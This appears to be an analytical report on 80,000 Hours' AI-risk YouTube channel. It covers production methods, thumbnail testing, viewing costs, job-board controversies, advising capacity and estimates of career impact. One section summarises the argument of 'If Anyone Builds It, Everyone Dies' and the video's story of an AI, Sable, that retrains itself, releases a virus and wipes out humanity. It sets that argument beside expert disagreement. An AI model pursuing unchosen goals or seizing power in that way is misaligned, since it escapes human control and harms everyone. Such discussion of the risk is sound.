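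Writing takes three or four weeks and delays everything else. The team was still changing both scripts at the last minute, which led to reshoots and added voiceovers. Filming takes only two or three days, in a rented studio with a hired crew and cinema cameras. Editing then takes about a month, and a single round of revisions can involve more than 200 comments, from "this cut feels fast" to questions about whether to reshoot a whole section. Colleagues, volunteers and technical advisers give feedback along the way.

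The team keeps working on a video after launch, mostly on its title and thumbnail. YouTube lets a channel show different versions to different viewers and compare the results. 80,000 Hours says the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after release, because it is hard to predict which will do well. At least two of the team's three winning thumbnails came after launch. A test runs for about six hours because the results often change a good deal between the third hour and the sixth. The team makes variations on what is working when a video is doing well, and tries something more different when it is struggling. Big text works, graphs do surprisingly well, and Floyd's face sometimes helps.

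The team also drops a clearly failing thumbnail without waiting for statistical significance. That makes sense when most of the views come in the first few days, but it makes the general lessons less reliable, because some of the dozens of versions will win short tests by luck. The one time the team tested thumbnails with paid advertisements before launch, the tests didn't predict the results well.

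Messinger called this testing crucial to the AI 2027 video. She also credited the topic, the cinematic look, Floyd's charm and knowledge, a strong opening, emotional weight, citations of serious researchers, and viewers' urge to share it. She thought endorsements, frequent uploads and subscriber numbers probably mattered less. The cinematic look was partly an accident, as the team had been aiming for something closer to the explainers made by the news site Vox.

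Her guesses are sensible, but two videos are too few to show which of them are right. Floyd presented both, Brooks directed both, and both looked expensive, so comparing them can't show how much those things mattered. The MechaHitler video also differed from the first in several ways at once, with a different topic, a weaker ending by Messinger's account, more existing subscribers and less novelty. The best outside evidence is about the topic. The BBC World Service had an unusual hit with its own video on AI 2027, and a YouTuber named Mithuna made one that did 8.1 times as well as her average. Neither video involved Floyd or Brooks. The subject therefore probably explains a good part of the first video's success, and the team can't use that subject for every video.

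### What an hour of viewing cost

Messinger's figures for December, with the staff time and the last row worked out from them, are as follows.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Staff time | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Total cost | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Published cost per hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
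| Total cost divided by hours | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The MechaHitler video cost more to shoot because the team travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area, hired a crew and a studio there, and bought props, some of which Messinger thought unnecessary. Its published cost of $0.39 per hour of viewing doesn't quite match the other numbers. It would require a total cost of about $163,000 or about 446,000 hours of viewing. This mismatch is small compared with the other uncertainties. For example, Messinger assumed, without asking her colleagues again, that the video took the same 450 hours of staff time as the first.

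Two costs have been published for the AI 2027 video, $126,000 in September and $160,000 in December, and the whole difference is in staff time. Floyd told Abramovitch and Chen that staff time came to about $75,200. Messinger's December total implies about $110,000, or $244 for each of the 450 staff hours. She says only that the total depends on some assumptions about how to count staff time. A charity can count salaries alone, or add overheads and the value of the other work staff would have done, so neither total is wrong. At the lower total, an hour of viewing cost $0.09.

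Eleven cents an hour is very cheap, but an hour on YouTube may be worth much less to the charity than an hour reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. However, most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. Messinger thought an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour on the website. On those estimates, the equivalent of one website hour cost between $0.34 and $34 for the AI 2027 video, and between about $1.25 and $125 for the MechaHitler video.

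That range is too wide to support many conclusions. At one end, the 1.4 million hours are worth 467,000 hours of reading, about three times the website's total for 2024. At the other, they are worth 4,700 hours, or 3% of that total. The charity hadn't measured anything that would narrow the range.

When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted a summary of its review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, divided its 2024 costs of $10.4 million by its 579,000 engagement hours and got $18 an hour. The AI 2027 video matches or beats that average if an hour of watching is worth at least about 1/157 of an hour of reading. For the MechaHitler video, the threshold is about 1/43. Both thresholds fall within Messinger's range, so a pessimist could think that even the channel's biggest hit was worse value than the charity's average.

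The comparison is rough, and it probably makes the videos look too good. The $10.4 million covers everything 80,000 Hours does, including its advising calls and job board, but the engagement hours exclude time spent on the calls and job board, and most of the time that came from paid marketing. An hour of its ordinary content must therefore have cost less than $18. Nearly two-thirds of the hours were spent on the podcast, and nobody has adjusted those for quality. Messinger wrote that even at 1/300, video was at the lower end of the cost range for programmes the charity considers worthwhile, but she didn't give the range. Her claim is plausible at $34 an hour but harder to believe at $125.

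### No end metric

In January 2026 a forum reader named Stien, from the research group Animal Charity Evaluators, asked what the team was evaluating for. Stien admired the videos but wrote that having many people watch them "does not equal changing the path we're on". Stien thought the numbers in the retrospective were great if the aim was awareness, but less useful if it was public discussion or pressure on politicians.

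Messinger replied that Stien was basically right, and that without an end metric "we don't know how much impact we're having!" She hoped to have a clearer answer within the next two quarters. The retrospective had already said that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what.

Stien also asked whether videos that are slow and expensive to make still make sense if powerful AI might come soon, or whether many quick, cheap posts would be better. Messinger thought that averaging more than three months per video would be bad, and wasn't sure whether to aim for one a week.

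Stien was asking partly on behalf of animal advocates, who have made many documentaries. Some of them, and some of their funders, want more because of personal experience or intuition. Stien's group had reviewed the research, and Stien offered its guide, *Better for Animals*, for comparison, but warned that some of the studies might date from a time when people used media very differently. Stien wrote that despite all those films, there was no clear evidence that documentaries are a cost-effective way to help animals.

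## The videos of 2026 and the route from viewer to career

### Jobs at AI companies

The argument over where the videos send people began in July 2025, about a week after the AI 2027 video came out. A forum commenter followed its links to 80,000 Hours' job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build AGI. The charity's article on whether to work at such companies was much less prominent. The commenter reckoned that if 1% of viewers considered changing careers, tens of thousands of people would follow the same path.

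The commenter was an academic who had written a report with OpenAI researchers and trusted the company more as a result. Meanwhile, the commenter wrote, OpenAI's leaders were putting clauses in contracts that could take away departing staff's equity if they criticised the company. By the commenter's account, Kokotajlo, whose scenario the video dramatised, temporarily gave up 85% of his family's net worth to be free to speak. The commenter also thought that safety staff at AI companies had often ended up helping to ship products, and that universities had lost potential independent critics.

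The commenter proposed mild remedies. 80,000 Hours could keep company jobs away from the top of the board in the week of a release, flag them as high-risk, or make people reach them through the article. It could also ask people a few questions first, as brokers do before selling a risky investment. The commenter thought people could do good inside these companies, but only with skill and some experience, and expected many viewers to be young.

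Another forum member, Geoffrey Miller, wanted the listings removed. He saw dozens of jobs at AI companies on the board, some in lobbying or in making AI more capable, and considered even the safety jobs mostly public relations. A reader called JackM replied that it was better to have people who worry about safety in those jobs than people who don't.

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, asked which listings Miller meant. *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, the forum's record of Barnes's posts, includes the board's policy, which is not to list jobs that advance capabilities at the leading companies and to list only those that can contribute meaningfully to safety. Barnes admitted that the team might misjudge some. Jason, a commenter, noted that the board describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, so a reader would assume that doing them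 well is good for the world. Barnes agreed that listings should meet that standard. The board would not list a harmful job in the hope that a decent person would do less damage in it, because Barnes considered that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

The policy used to be looser. In February 2024, a colleague of Barnes's wrote that working at a leading AI company could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and gave this as the core reason for listing such jobs. That summer, Barnes wrote about losing confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, but said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After complaints, Barnes's team added that it did not necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI. One critic replied that many people would still read any listing as an endorsement.

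Barnes's answer deals with Miller's complaint better than with the academic's. Barnes said the board might list a job in which the average recruit would make things worse, if the board's own users would do better because they typically know effective altruism's ideas, though Barnes could not think of an actual case. That assumption is reasonable for people who have spent years reading the charity's articles, but much weaker for someone who has just arrived from YouTube. So the case for warning labels grew stronger once the video went viral, even if every listed job was a good one.

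### The argument behind the stories

In July 2025 the team had avoided making a video that argued directly that AI poses an existential risk, because it thought such a video might need viewers' trust. After two successful videos, 80,000 Hours felt it had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to present at least one full argument for fearing a loss of control over AI. It found one in a recent bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

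Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, had spent decades on AI safety research before deciding that it would be too little, too late, and turning to warning the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, their colleague Max Harms summarised the book's argument that if people build something vastly smarter than themselves and its goals differ from theirs, its actions will probably kill everyone. Harms thinks the goals will differ by default, because training rewards behaviour and can leave an AI with aims its makers never intended. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, for example, but they invented birth control, and understanding what evolution selected for doesn't make them care about it.

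Most of the dispute is about the words "by default". Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours' podcast a few months later that there is no particularly compelling argument that this will happen by default, though it is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Companies currently train AIs on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects the AIs to learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than develop the long-term ambitions that would make seizing power useful. He also expects to see many of the problems in advance.

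The video lasts about 40 minutes and mixes a story, the argument and interviews. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, hoping to understand his whole worldview rather than get a summary of the book. He also spoke to the congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. According to 80,000 Hours, Foster, Ball and Patel had a range of views on the book, and the video also covers where the team disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. This addresses one of the main complaints about the AI 2027 video, which had told viewers little about how much experts disagreed.

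The story comes from the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and follows an AI named Sable. The team simplified or dropped some details to save time, such as the large set of mathematical problems Sable works on and a later pandemic that comes in several waves.

Other changes brought Sable closer to existing AI. In the book, it reasons in raw strings of numbers, thinks as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips, and subtly influences how training changes it. In the video, it reasons in tokens (the small pieces of text that chatbots read and write), runs as many separate copies, and retrains itself. 80,000 Hours wanted to show that a scaled-up version of current technology might be dangerous enough without a breakthrough in design, though it didn't think the book's version was unrealistic. Reasoning in text does give the humans in the story a better chance, since they can at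 least try to read what the AI is thinking.

Some viewers got lost, including one who couldn't tell how Sable stopped its competitors, why its virus "stopped at 10%", or why it went on to wipe people out. This viewer wrote that perhaps the point was that nobody could know Sable's motives, but that the video should have said so if it was. This confusion is more serious than an ordinary plot hole because the book's argument depends on an AI having goals that nobody chose, and a viewer who thinks the writers forgot to give Sable a motive has missed that premise. Another viewer, who had worked on research into factory farming documentaries, thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one.

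The video came out in the first three months of 2026. 80,000 Hours has not published its view count, but the channel's first three videos together had passed 16 million views by about June. The first had more than ten million and the MechaHitler video more than three million, which leaves roughly three million at most. So the video probably did no better than the MechaHitler one, though even one or two million people is a lot for an argument about human extinction. This doesn't settle whether such a video needs more trust, because the team again presented the argument as a thriller and this time already had many subscribers.

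### The Sam Altman video

The channel's fourth video, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, came out around June 2026. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the company's chief executive. The staff revolted, and within five days Altman was back and key board members were out. In 80,000 Hours' *New video from AI in Context*, the team wrote that its earlier videos had never fully dealt with what holds the makers of AI accountable. The team treats the episode as a public test of OpenAI's checks on power, and says they did "not that well".

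The team asked several of the former board members and executives involved for interviews but got none, so it relied largely on others' reporting. The video's source list includes two books about Altman and OpenAI and a long magazine investigation. Reardon, who had criticised the channel's first video for lacking an argument, praised this one for showing what people face when they try to put goodness first in AI.

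The channel released four videos in 11 months, with an average gap of over three and a half months. Messinger had hoped to keep the gaps to three months or less. The longest wait was for the *If Anyone Builds It* video, because the team spent more time on the script and decided against a release around the holidays. Writing remained the main constraint. The team planned to have Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer work on separate scripts at once, and Brooks has the writing credit on the Altman video. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised three more jobs to support Floyd: an operational partner, a part-time co-writer and a part-time assistant.

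By then, the channel's MechaHitler video had also won a Webby, an internet award, in the category that the public votes on.

### What to do next

The team thought it could have made the next steps clearer in its first two videos. For the *If Anyone Builds It* video, it built a new page that sorted visitors by whether they needed more context, more skills, or a list of opportunities. A forum reader liked the video but noticed that the page offered little to people who won't work in AI safety. The reader suggested adding places to donate and ways to meet others, or at least explaining why learning more was so important.

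The page for the Altman video, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, sorts people by the influence they already have. It has separate routes for staff at leading AI companies, people with political or public influence (officials, journalists, academics, anyone with a large following), and professionals in fields such as law, finance, security and education. Each route includes a short case for acting now. For example, public opinion on AI has not yet split along party lines, so the charity thinks messages about it may be unusually effective for a while.

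This partly answers the complaint. A lawyer or a teacher can use the page without looking for a job in AI safety. The same collection of recent articles, in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, also includes guides to advocacy and non-technical work. But a student or a retired shopkeeper fits none of the three routes and would mainly get a newsletter. Most of a mass audience has no special influence over AI. The AI 2027 video had offered those viewers more: a tool for writing to a representative and, later, an open letter to sign.

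The advice for company staff also bears on the dispute about job links. 80,000 Hours tells them that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are people who had left: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo. These cases support the view that a job at an AI company can be worth having, but much of the good came after the person quit. The charity also picked successes, so the examples don't show how often people join with good intentions and achieve little.

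### More applicants than places

At the start of 2026, the video team had four of the charity's 50 staff, and career services, which covers advising, headhunting and the job board, had 12. Career services' results are much easier to count than the video team's, and the charity's descriptions of the teams reflect this. In its strategy of May 2026, 80,000 Hours says advisers should help people work out how to do the most good and headhunters should help fill important jobs. It says the video team's goal is to produce high-quality narrative videos about AI risk, but not what effect the videos should have on viewers.

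Advising was already short of places before the channel existed. Applications rose by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 while the number of calls fell by 7%, leaving about one call for every seven applications. 80,000 Hours then became more selective, which cut calls by about another 20%, though it had also begun inviting promising people to talk. In early 2026 it had four advisers and planned roughly 300 calls for the quarter.

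If one view in a thousand of the AI 2027 video had led to an application, the charity would have received about 8,900 applications, nearly as many as in all of 2024. It would have had to reject most of them. Extra applicants help an advising service only if some are better candidates than the people it would have advised anyway, so a large number of applications from viewers might not mean that the video had helped.

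Although the job board has no such limit, employers can hire only so many people. Barnes told one frustrated applicant that people with great credentials often lack the particular skills or background a job needs, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. A commenter compared this to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The charity's advice on becoming a better applicant describes a hiring manager with 500 applications who has to skip any that don't immediately stand out.

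80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. Employers still gave it a median score of eight out of ten, but the number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024. Viewers of the videos may have contributed to that increase, as may many other things, including a general rise in interest in AI. The charity doesn't say where the weaker candidates came from.

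A large audience looks most useful for headhunting. De Santis (2026) explained in a hiring post that August that the team searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates and passes the best on to employers. It had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. But roughly half the people employers eventually hired had never been in the database. Ten million views may well have reached a few such people. De Santis suggested looking for them through fellowships and partner organisations, which have already done some screening, and did not mention the videos.

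### How many viewers change careers?

80,000 Hours has not published any count of viewers who applied for advice, joined a course or changed jobs because of a video. As of early September 2026, the latest update in its *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025.

According to that update, visits to the charity's website fell in 2025, although the first two videos drew more than 11 million views in the second half of the year. 80,000 Hours attributes the fall mainly to its cuts in marketing. Traffic from the videos didn't make up for the loss of traffic from advertisements, which suggests that only a small share of viewers clicked through to the site. The figures don't show who those viewers were.

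The table below shows how much depends on the missing number. The rates are invented for illustration, but the costs and view counts are the ones Messinger gave in December 2025.

| Assumed rate of career changes | AI 2027 video: changes | Cost of each | MechaHitler video: changes | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 views | 89 | $1,800 | 27 | $6,400 |
| One per million views | 9 | $18,000 | 3 | $64,000 |
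| One per ten million views | 1 | $180,000 | 0.3 | $640,000 |

Nobody can tell by intuition which of these rows is right. If each view of the AI 2027 video counts as one person, the academic's guess that 1% of viewers would consider a new career means 89,000 people. The top row is right if one in a thousand of them changed careers, and the middle row is right if one in ten thousand did.

80,000 Hours' total spending in 2024, divided by the 142 job board placements it knows of from that year, comes to about $73,000 per placement. This overstates the cost of a placement, because the spending also covered everything else the charity does, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times higher. At $73,000 each, the AI 2027 video would have had to change only two or three careers to justify its cost. With three times as many placements, each would cost about $24,000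 and the video would need about seven career changes, which still doesn't sound like many from 8.9 million views.

But the $160,000 is only the cost of the video. If the website and the advisers deserve half the credit for a viewer's new job, every cost in the table doubles. Some viewers would also have made the same move without the video. The headhunters try to allow for this. In the first half of 2025, they counted 15 hires of people whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. A video team can't check with employers like this. It would have to ask viewers, whose memories of what changed their minds may be unreliable, or compare them with similar people who never saw the video. Few others in the field do better. An audit of 17 programmes that develop talent for AI safety found that none had published a comparison group, and that those which mentioned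 what would have happened without them had only asked their participants.
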